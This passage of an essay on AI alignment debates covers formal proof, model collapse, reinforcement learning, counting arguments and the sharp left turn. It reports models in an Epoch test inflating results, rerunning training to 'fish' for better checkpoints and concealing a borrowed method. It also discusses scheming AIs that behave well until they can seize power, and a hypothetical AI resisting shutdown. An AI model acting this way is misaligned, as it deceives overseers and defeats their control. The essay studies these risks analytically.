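Christiano responded to the example of calculus by arguing that people can divide up anything they can formalise. Lean is close to an ideal test of this claim. A large Lean project consists of many files, and each file proves statements that other files use. An agent that wants to use a statement needs to understand the statement but not its proof, because Lean has already checked the proof. In Ought's relay, people lost much of their shift to reading a stranger's notes and worrying about bugs in the stranger's code. In Lean, the statement that takes the place of those notes is often a few lines long, and nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

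Some of the resulting projects are far too large for one mind. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Buzzard, who had been working on his own Lean proof when Anthropic finished first, needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores to check it (Xena's *FLT*, 2026). The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills hundreds of journal articles by about 100 authors. In Axiom's formalisation, the file with the main statement draws on more than 900 others. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the explanation accompanying the Riemann hypothesis proof exceeds 250,000 pages.

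So Christiano was right about formal knowledge, at least for workers who can already read it. The proofs of Fermat's theorem and the classification show only that the work of checking and filling in details can be divided well, because they followed arguments that people had already found, but the Navier–Stokes result was new.

Formal proof also weakens the dilemma between understanding the work and following instructions blindly, because it concentrates the need for understanding in the main statement. Somebody still has to know what that statement means. Buzzard gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The attempt looks right, and Lean accepts it as meaningful. But it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

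An expert spots this at once with Fermat. Axiom's theorem is much harder to read, because its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. That is a lot to read, though only about 2% of the 250,000 lines behind the statement. A gap between statement and intention can also be innocent. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result at all.

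A mathematician can therefore give an order, ignore how an enormous team carries it out, and still know what came back. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano relied on this possibility in 2018. It works because a theorem completely describes what the mathematician wanted. Yudkowsky's example of the opposite situation was a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Anyone can test whether it solves the cube, but that test wouldn't detect the signals. Even Lean projects have this problem to a small degree, because Lean checks only whether the theorem is true. AI-written code could in theory delete all of Buzzard's files, so he put Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, before compiling them.

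### Training on a model's own output

Some sceptics think bootstrapping must fail for a more general reason. They argue that a model trained on its own writing should get worse, just as a copy of a copy does.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained a fresh copy of the model on that text, and repeated this. When the ninth-generation model was given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

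The mechanism is easiest to see with a bell curve. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from it, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from that curve, and keeps going. Samples often miss rare values, and the next curve then makes those values even rarer. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation. About 37% of it is left after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500. The errors accumulate because each new curve is fitted only to samples from the previous one.

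This is a sound result about a procedure that few developers would follow. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found that keeping a random 10% of the original text made the damage minor. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), compared replacing old data with adding to it. In a simple regression model, replacing the data every time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth is ten times as bad as the first. If every generation's data stays in the pool, the new errors count for less and less, and the total grows like

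1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the original error. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

Keeping real data stops the decline, but improving the model takes something more, such as filtering its outputs. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 79% of the accepted solutions are right, and the next model learns from those. If the checker accepted right and wrong solutions equally often, the figure would stay at 30%. Feng and colleagues, in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), found that even imperfect checkers prevented collapse in two tasks, computing matrix eigenvalues and summarising news articles.

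The results in the dispute over model collapse therefore roughly match Yudkowsky's two cases. A model trained on its own unselected output gets worse, but it can improve if that output has to pass an informative check. Model collapse gives no reason to expect reasoning models to fail, since they learn mainly from checks on their output.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything to the base model

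Training by reward, as in DeepSeek's recipe, is a kind of reinforcement learning. A subtler objection is that this training works only by bringing out what the base model could already do. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Reward can strengthen a habit that sometimes appears, but it's less obvious how it could create a new one.

Yue and colleagues put this to the test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, then

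pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions the same number of attempts. The trained versions did much better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another comparison, with 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved every problem that the trained version solved, plus four more. On this evidence, training had made good answers much more frequent but had also eliminated some approaches that occasionally worked.

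Lucky guesses complicate the measure because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To account for this, Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found valid solutions to most of the hardest problems they examined. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. With that check, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models on some benchmarks, however many attempts both had.

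Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and programming. On some of the puzzles, the starting model failed on every attempt and the trained model succeeded every time. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On tasks it already did well, training sometimes did not widen the range of problems it could solve. The starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's much larger model, so it was not a plain base model. Still, the result is a direct counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning can never add anything.

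AlphaGo Zero is an older counterexample, because it began with random weights and had no hidden skill at Go to bring out. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ from it in this respect. They attribute the difference partly to the vast number of possible sentences, which forces a language model to stay near what it already knows.

I doubt the distinction matters much at the far end anyway.

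A base model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including a correct 60-page proof of an open conjecture. With enough attempts it "could already" write that proof, but so could a program that types random characters. In practice, training can make the difference between getting the proof in a few hours and not getting it in billions of years. Yudkowsky's version of the worry was more careful. He worried that amplification can go only as far as the thing being amplified allows. But a model trained on most of what people have written may have a great deal in it to amplify.

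### Where checking is slow or noisy

Reasoning models learn from having their answers scored, so their gains might be expected to stop at tasks where answers aren't scored. AI research is a good place to look for such a limit, and it is also the field Yudkowsky chose for his test. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave modern systems the same kind of task.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch based on a recent human invention, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Anthropic's Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper on this technique. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access, and instructions to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques.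 Its method also slowed training, and with equal running time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported more than they had achieved. They reran nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, which it never mentioned. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results.

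This test covered one invention and a handful of models. It also doesn't show what happens without any check, because the agents had a score to aim for. Their difficulty was that each measurement required a training run and luck could change the result. AI does much better where measurement is quick and exact. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI-written version of a small program used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure system. The AI's version beat the best human versions by more than 15%, and experts judged its strategy similar to theirs "but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a training method that people devised in 2024, which cut a standard training run from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Muon is much closer to what Yudkowsky asked for.

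Newer tests support the same conclusion. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models, given 12 hours and powerful processors, had fallen short of the target on 25 machine learning research problems. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes agents' failures to a lack of creativity and judgement, and leaves open how quickly better training could fix that.

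But the limit is moving. *ImportAI 449* (Import AI, 2026) reports that scores on a test of whether models can train other models rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models by people's standards on ordinary office work, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best models met 65% of those standards on average. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Gains shrink as checks become slower and noisier, but nobody has found a point where the gains stop.

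### What is left of the 2018 premises

Today's bootstrapped systems have not refuted Yudkowsky's premise that a loop needs an outside judge to keep improving. The best-documented successes have such a judge. Zuo and colleagues found that a model can improve for a while when it is trained on agreement among its own answers, but a similar loop that Shafayat and colleagues ran for longer collapsed. Today's systems do refute the claim that bootstrapping can't produce expert ability, but Yudkowsky didn't make that claim, and his treatment of AlphaGo is incompatible with it.

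No one has yet tested Yudkowsky's central premise, that ignorant one-day agents can't invent something like Hessian-free optimisation while understanding what they do. A fair test would need a model that had never read any calculus. Epoch withheld only one paper, and its agents still failed. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano predicted that fully automated demonstrations on tasks of that difficulty wouldn't come until "very close to the end".

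Today's systems don't challenge the premise that exact imitation is harder than superior performance, because developers pursued superior performance instead. Christiano's plan excited Yudkowsky because exact imitation of people would "bypass the usual dooms of reinforcement learning". Reasoning models got good at mathematics through reinforcement learning, so their success is little evidence about whether the safer route would have worked.

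Recent proofs also don't refute the premise that good intentions help only as far as understanding goes, except where someone can state exactly what they want as a theorem. Epoch's agents had a less precise target, and they found a way to raise the score without improving the method. Their reasoning shows that they knew this. Epoch's researchers discovered it only by checking the work themselves.

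## The charge that a pessimistic argument proves too much

No AI system has yet tested Yudkowsky's central premise, but critics can sometimes test an argument without waiting for a new system. They can check whether the same reasoning would also prove something everyone knows is false. If it would, the argument proves too much, and something is wrong with it even if nobody can say what.

To show that a pessimistic argument proves too much, a critic needs what philosophers call a parallel argument, one that reasons in the same way from premises at least as well supported but reaches a conclusion known to be false. Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, measures the strength of the charge by how clearly the two arguments match, how clearly the parallel argument's premises are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false.

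### Gaunilo's island

The model case begins in 1078, when Anselm of Canterbury tried to prove that God exists. He defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Someone who denies that God exists still understands this definition, so such a being exists at least in that person's mind. But Anselm held that existing in reality is greater than existing only in the mind. If the being existed only in the mind, people could conceive of a greater one, which contradicts the definition. So it must exist in reality.

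The monk Gaunilo, in *In Behalf of the Fool*, replied with a story about a lost island more excellent than any inhabited country. Anyone who hears the story understands it, so the island exists in the mind. If it existed only there, any real country would be more excellent, and the island wouldn't be the most excellent. So the island must exist. Gaunilo wrote, "I know not which I ought to regard as the greater fool," himself if he accepted this proof or the person who offered it in earnest.

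Gaunilo believed in God and objected only to Anselm's proof. Juthe gives the general rule that a parallel argument refutes the reasoning behind a claim but doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Likewise, a critic who shows that an argument for an AI catastrophe proves too much hasn't shown that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Anselm meant his argument as a strict proof, whereas most arguments about AI are meant only to make their conclusions probable. Govier's *Logical Analogies* (1985) defends using the method on arguments like these too. In one of her examples, the writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin because nearly all heroin addicts started with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts started by drinking water.

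The critic can show that an argument is bad without finding the faulty step. Juthe's best illustration comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who was answering an argument that inferred from what people have most reason to do that the universe has a moral government. Mackie imagined a general who accepts that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army must withdraw or be wiped out. The general also believes that he mustn't withdraw or lose the army. He concludes that the enemy isn't advancing in overwhelming strength. Anyone can tell that this is bad reasoning, even if they can't name the hidden assumption that what we ought to do can settle a question of fact.

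### How a defender can reply

One reply is that the two cases differ in a relevant way. Anselm promised that if anyone found something else that fitted his reasoning, he would "give him his lost island, not to be lost again". He thought people could conceive of an island as having a beginning, and so as not existing, but couldn't conceive of the greatest possible being that way. In the twentieth century, Alvin Plantinga added that no island could be the greatest possible, because more palm trees would always improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* answers that palm trees eventually crowd an island, and that the parody works just as well with something that has a maximum, such as the best possible score on a test.

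Any two cases differ somehow, so a defender of the argument has to show that the difference affects the disputed step. Yudkowsky did this when he distinguished AlphaGo from loops that have no outside judge.

A defender can also accept the second conclusion. Juthe imagines someone who wants marijuana legalised because it is no more dangerous than alcohol. An opponent answers that driving without a seat belt should then be legal, since it is no more dangerous than hang-gliding. This is a problem for a supporter of seat-belt laws, but a committed libertarian can accept both conclusions. *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains the general pattern, in which a valid argument gives one person a reason to believe its conclusion and another a reason to reject a premise. The reasonable reaction depends on whether a person is more confident that the premises are true or that the conclusion is false.

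Otherwise the defender has to repair the argument. Podhoretz could have compared people who smoke marijuana with similar people who don't. If the smokers were much more likely to go on to heroin, the same argument couldn't be made about water, because everyone drinks it. But the repaired argument depends on a comparison that the original never made, and that comparison might not show such a difference.

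### Counting schemers and counting functions

The clearest use of the charge in AI safety concerns scheming. An AI schemes if it behaves well during training and testing because it plans to gain power later for its own purposes. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for expecting this. A model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward without scheming, but almost any long-term goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, would give a schemer a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

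Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) answered with a parallel argument about overfitting in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network overfits if it learns its training examples but fails on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, but one that overfits can do almost anything on them. By this argument, more possible networks overfit than don't, so training will probably produce one that overfits, other things being equal.

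Even for a tiny problem, an enormous number of functions fit the training data. Suppose a network receives ten yes-or-no inputs and should answer yes when at least six of them are yes. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. The developers label 512 of them and train the network until it gets all 512 right. A function that fits those labels can give either answer in each of the other 512 cases, so 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) functions fit. Only one of these functions is right in all the other cases, and fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ are right in even 90% of them. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would get about half the new cases right. But a small network learns this rule easily and gets nearly all the new cases right.

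Now suppose the developers choose all 1,024 correct answers by tossing a coin. As before, 2⁵¹² functions fit the 512 labels, but no network can be expected to do better than chance on the other 512 answers. The count is the same as for the earlier problem, which networks solve easily, so it can't be used on its own to predict whether a network will succeed.

Belrose and Pope make the same point with an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add two four-digit numbers. The networks learned to generalise from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. They did so even though the number of functions that fit those 992 answers has about 430 million digits, and the share of these functions that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate.

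According to Belrose and Pope, researchers before deep learning commonly assumed that a model with more adjustable parameters than training examples was bound to overfit. The success of large networks was therefore a capability surprise. It showed that the overfitting argument has a false conclusion, which Belrose and Pope need for their parallel with the pessimistic argument. The overfitting argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more bad functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

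Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and close to chance on anything else, so a defender can't argue that networks generalise only because they can't represent the bad functions. Many had weights quite close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training rarely ends up at one of these bad networks, even though they surround the good one.

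In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges draws another parallel with creationists who count the possible sequences of a protein. A protein 100 amino acids long has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and hardly any of them do anything useful, so creationists conclude that no random process could have found the useful ones. But natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, rather than drawing whole proteins at random. The parallel is apt, although comparing opponents with creationists may not persuade them. Juthe cites research by Bryan Whaley in which audiences rated people who argued by ridiculing analogies as less ethical and less competent.

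### Which possibilities to count, and how to weight them

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. But people can divide up the outcomes in many ways, and the principle doesn't determine which is right. A die has six faces, which suggests a probability of one in six for each. A falling die can also point in any direction in space, and if every direction were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. Dividing the outcomes into "a six" and "not a six" would give each a probability of one half.

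Counting arguments usually allow for exceptions. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a general form in which the more numerous outcome is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. A defender can therefore say that overfitting is a case where such a reason turned up. This makes the argument consistent with the evidence, but also much weaker. Researchers had no such reason before they trained large networks, and anyone who relied on the counting argument then would have been confidently wrong.

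A better defence is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training produces weights, which work more like a program than like a list of answers, and many different programs can compute the same function. So suppose that every string of *N* bits is a program, and that the computer stops reading when it reaches the end of the instructions. If a rule takes *k* bits to write down, the other *N* − *k* bits can be anything, and the share of all strings that follow the rule is

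2^(*N* − *k*) / 2^*N* = 2^(−*k*)

Suppose the "at least six" rule takes 50 bits, so its share is 2⁻⁵⁰. A program that memorises has to store 1,024 separate answers. The 512 labels fix half of those answers, and only one table in 2⁵¹² matches them all, so the memorising programs that fit the labels have a combined share of at most 2⁻⁵¹². The rule's share is at least 2⁴⁶² (about 10¹³⁹) times as large. Programs that follow the rule with a few exceptions also fit, but each exception takes extra bits to specify, and these programs are still right in most cases.

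This count gives the correct answer for both versions of the problem. It favours generalising when there is a short rule to find, but not when the labels come from coin tosses. So the parody refutes only those counting arguments that give every function, or every goal, the same weight.

The repaired argument for scheming depends on whether a schemer takes less to specify than a model with the goals its developers intended, and no longer on how many goals a schemer could have. Some people think a schemer does take less, because training could give it a very simple goal, while a well-behaved model needs a complicated one. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous and may just be another word for "likely". They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to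 a subtle sign that nobody is testing it. These are educated guesses about what is easy for networks to learn, but researchers can test them by experiment.

Belrose and Pope discuss another way to separate the two cases. The philosopher Michael Huemer restricts the principle of indifference to things that explain other things. If an AI has a separate component that holds its goal, and that goal explains its behaviour, then perhaps it is legitimate to count goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce such a component, because keeping a general-purpose planner ready for any possible goal is inefficient, and training usually gets better results by shaping the whole network for its task.

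Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are precise enough to count. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where the dots are nearly always flies, both aims serve the frog about equally well, so natural selection doesn't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think there is no hidden fact about what the frog wants, and that a frog which behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters. Pessimists worry that an AI that becomes powerful will face situations unlike its training, as if the frog moved to a pond where the dots weren't flies. Good behaviour so far is weaker evidence of how the AI would act there. Belrose and Pope can point to work by John Miller and colleagues, who found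 that performance in training predicts performance on new data well, even when the new data looks fairly different. It's unclear how far that extends to an AI that could take power.

Some defenders reply that people solved overfitting through deliberate work and haven't yet solved scheming. That is partly right, though the results on wider networks suggest that ordinary training prevents much of the overfitting by itself. A more important difference is that developers can detect overfitting by trying the network on new examples, while a schemer tries to pass their tests. This makes scheming more dangerous if it happens, but not more likely, so it doesn't defend the counting argument.

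### Science and companies as parallels to the 2018 argument

On the face of it, Yudkowsky's dilemma about one-day agents also rules out modern science. The parallel below is a reconstruction.

| The 2018 argument | The parallel about science |
|---|---|
| Each agent starts with arithmetic and has one day. | Each scientist is born knowing nothing and has one career. |
| No agent can learn enough alone to invent Hessian-free optimisation. | No scientist can learn enough alone to design every part of an airliner. |
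| A group can go beyond what its members can learn only by following instructions blindly. | The same. |
| So the agents can't invent the method with understanding. | So people can't design airliners with understanding. |

The last line on the right is false, because engineers do design airliners and aren't clerks copying symbols. If the two columns match, something on the left is wrong too.

They don't match on time. Suppose each member of a group works for a time *T* and needs a time *L* to learn enough to contribute. Then *N* members supply

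*N* × (*T* − *L*)

of useful work, or none at all if *L* is longer than *T*. A thousand engineers who each study for 10 years of a 40-year career supply 30,000 years of work. If an agent has one day and needs two years to learn the mathematics, it supplies nothing, and neither do a trillion such agents.

In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the reader who doubted that ten-minute scientists could get far compared them with alchemists. An alchemist could think through only so much in a lifetime, and alchemists partly overcame this limit by distilling what they had learned for the next generation. The history of science shows that Yudkowsky's argument depends on *L*, but not that it proves too much, because he had already exempted a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. Christiano hoped to make *L* very small by giving each agent only a fragment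 of the knowledge, and we can't tell from the example of airliners whether he could.

Large companies are a closer parallel, because some of their workers need very little training. Someone can learn one job on an assembly line in an hour and help build a car they could never design. But the company has managers who know what each part of the line is for, and Yudkowsky's group has no such managers.

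A brain has no manager either. No neuron ever understands calculus, yet brains invented it. This parallel refutes the claim that parts without understanding can never form a capable whole, but Yudkowsky didn't make that claim.

### What the Chinese Room comparison concedes

Searle used the Chinese Room to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since the person following the rules doesn't understand Chinese. The brain is a parallel case, since no neuron understands Chinese but many people do.

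Yudkowsky sides with Searle's critics, who think that the room as a whole can understand Chinese. Searle inferred that the room lacks understanding because a part of it lacks understanding. Yudkowsky brought up the room because he saw the same mistake, in reverse, in the careless optimist's inference that a group must be aligned because its members are. Both inferences assume that a property of the parts carries over to the whole.

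In making this comparison, he therefore accepts that a group can do what none of its members understands. Critics who cite science, companies or brains as evidence of this are not disagreeing with him. He had separate doubts about how far one-day agents would get, because of their short lives and limited intelligence.

The charge might still work against his claim about alignment. At a company that makes vaccines (again, the parallel is a reconstruction), neither the lorry driver nor the clerk who orders the glass can tell whether the vials contain a vaccine or a poison. If good intentions apply only to what a person understands, the driver's good intentions do nothing to make the cargo safe.

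Whether the parallel with companies refutes the argument depends on how strong the conclusion is. If the conclusion is only that decent staff don't guarantee a decent company, Yudkowsky can accept it as true, since tobacco firms employed plenty of decent clerks. If the conclusion is that a company with decent staff will do harm, the parallel does refute the argument, because vaccine makers save many lives.

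Yudkowsky stated the weaker version. He wrote that "some additional assumption" was needed to conclude that the whole group is aligned, and that he didn't know which one Christiano had in mind. For vaccine makers, several things could justify such an assumption, including inspectors who test the vials, courts, and managers who know what the product is for. Christiano's own assumption was that nothing in the group would be pushing towards harmful results. The weaker version can't refute this assumption, so Yudkowsky relied on his other objections for that, such as the difficulty of imitating people safely.

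### Katja Grace's corporations

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used companies to test the broader case for catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). That case holds that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people because good ones are hard to specify, and that AI systems with bad goals and superhuman abilities will probably take control of the future.

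Grace then applied the argument to corporations instead of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, nobody has found a way to make those goals match humanity's, and corporations can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, they would take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations cause serious harm, but few people expect them to end the world.

Grace anticipated the obvious answers. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. They may also not be smart enough to take over, or not coherent enough, since departments feud and employees look after themselves. These differences are relevant, and the first is a strong one because a company that planned to wipe out humanity would need its own staff to help. But Grace pointed out that none of them appears in the original argument. If the world is safe from corporations because of these differences, anyone making the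 argument about AI has to add them as premises and show that AI systems lack the same protections.

The repaired argument would be that AI systems will take control if they have bad goals, are far more capable than any company, act coherently, and don't need people's cooperation. This is more convincing than the original but requires more evidence, some of which will come from capability surprises. The team of 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem was already the size of a large company, and it had no employees who could refuse to take part. As AI systems become more capable and depend less on people, Grace's comparison with corporations will be less reassuring.

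## Whether a limit on capability is also a limit on alignment

The argument that Grace tested against corporations gets stronger as AI systems become more capable. But Yudkowsky's 2018 argument would be weaker if systems like Christiano's turned out to be more capable than Yudkowsky expected. A capability surprise can therefore strengthen one pessimistic argument and weaken another, depending on what each claims about capability.

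### Three roles for a claim about capability

Some arguments claim that the safe method will be too weak. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, for example, Yudkowsky expected the plan to "just plain fail (if you use weak AIs to try to imitate humans)". Such capability-limit arguments hold that a certain kind of system can't reach some level of ability, so they lose a premise if somebody builds that kind of system and it reaches that level.

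Other arguments claim that the unsafe method will be strong. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team would eventually build an AI that "can gain mastery of fields like physics, bioengineering, and psychology", probably without special training for its most impressive feats. Anyone who expects AI to level off well before that point has to reject his prediction, and each capability surprise makes the prediction harder to reject.

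Under another group of arguments, called alignment-limit arguments, a system can become capable without coming to pursue what its developers intended. Soares, for example, argues that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that an AI's abilities will carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its good behaviour will. He predicts great ability, so the arrival of great ability can't refute his argument.

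| What the argument claims | What a capability surprise does to the claim |
|---|---|
| The safe method will be too weak | Weakens it, if the safe method produced the ability |
| The unsafe method will be strong | Supports it |
| Strength will come without the intended goals | Leaves it where it was |

The condition in the top row is easy to forget. The success of reasoning models is little evidence for or against Christiano's scheme, because developers didn't use it to train them.

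Many arguments combine these claims. Yudkowsky thought a careful team would have to solve extra problems that a careless team could ignore, and that solving them would probably add about two years of development. If the careless team reaches dangerous abilities sooner than anyone expected, the careful team has less time to finish. The surprise then makes a catastrophe more likely, even though nobody has learned anything new about alignment.

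Soares says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability while its alignment held up. He can't say in advance what the thresholds are, but he hopes to know them when he sees them. He also concedes that his view has the inconvenient property that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Anyone who wants to test the alignment-limit argument therefore has to look at how a new system behaves as well as what it can do.

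### Feedback on beliefs and feedback on goals

The main reason to keep the two limits apart is that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, illustrates this with a model that tends to guess that the answers to logarithm problems begin with the digit 2, because nearly all of them did in its training data. When the model later uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong. The model looks for the error, finds the bad logarithm and recalculates it. Its developers never had to know about the habit, because needing a working simulation gave the model enough reason to fix it.

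Suppose the developers tried to train the model to be nice, but their raters also gave high marks to flattery. The model ends up valuing both being nice and having people depend on it. It may well notice its desire for dependence, but that desire doesn't cause any simulation to fail. Whether the model gets rid of the desire depends on what else it wants, and it could just as easily decide to get rid of the niceness.

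Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose that each task has a 1% chance of exposing a particular flaw in a model's abilities, and that the model fixes the flaw once exposed. The chance that the flaw survives 500 tasks is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A flaw in the model's goals becomes less likely to persist only while somebody is looking for it and can recognise it, so it has no such rate of decay.

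The essay also argues that developers can teach a model abilities carelessly, but not values. If they meant to train a model on weather data and loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it would still know more than before. But a small mistake in training its values can select for the wrong ones. For example, a model that really cared about people might stop in the middle of ten million calculus problems to consider whether this was the best use of its time. A model with an odder goal, more compatible with doing calculus all day, would score better, so training would favour that goal even though nobody intended it.

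None of this is experimental evidence, and the calculus example is a guess about which goals would score best. But the point about bridges seems right. People also learn a lot from failed projects about how to do things, and much less about what they ought to want.

### The sharp left turn

Soares uses this asymmetry to predict what he calls the sharp left turn, in which AI systems start working very well in areas far from their training and their alignment fails at the same time. He was elaborating on a point from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, as Steven Byrnes notes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*.

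In one thought experiment, a company called OpenMind trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to pursue whatever objective the operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and gives good answers to moral dilemmas. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes much more capable. The training that stopped it from fooling itself about unlikely dangers still works, but the training that made it accept being switched off does not, because an AI that can plan well will see that it can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it keeps running.

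Soares explains the difference by comparing capability to a well that things slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and making plans that work, so they all push a system towards the same skills. But skill in planning can serve any goal, and Soares sees no comparable force pulling an AI's goals towards the ones its developers prefer.

Soares's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it gave them hunger and a desire for sex. When people became clever enough to understand genes, they still didn't eat or have sex in order to spread them, and they invented condoms. They also learned to fly faster, higher and with heavier cargo than any other animal, without redesigning their own brains. He stresses that an AI wouldn't have to redesign itself either.

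This is only one case, so a good deal depends on why it happened. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, has a different explanation. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Human culture got round this. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, which over a 20-year generation comes to

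2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Natural selection makes one update in that time. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human progress took off because an enormous amount of learning suddenly stopped being lost.

AI developers don't waste learning on anything like that scale. According to Pope, they would repeat evolution's mistake only if they built a learner whose objective doesn't include human values, gave it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, and let it run without supervision. He also rejects the condom example, because modern people grow up and learn their values in the modern world. He thinks of them as a new training run in a new environment, rather than as ancient humans trained on the savannah and then moved to a city.

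*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* accepts for the sake of argument that Pope has explained the jump in human capability, but objects to his conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. That standard would rule out most historical comparisons. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute Pope's explanation. If he is right about culture, evolution still shows that a process can produce a capable mind with goals unlike those it selected for. It is much weaker evidence that the change will be sudden, or that it will happen to systems whose developers are monitoring them.

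Pope names two ways rapid progress could happen: AI systems doing AI research and AI systems collecting their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and points out that researchers can study early versions of both in current systems.

### X and only X

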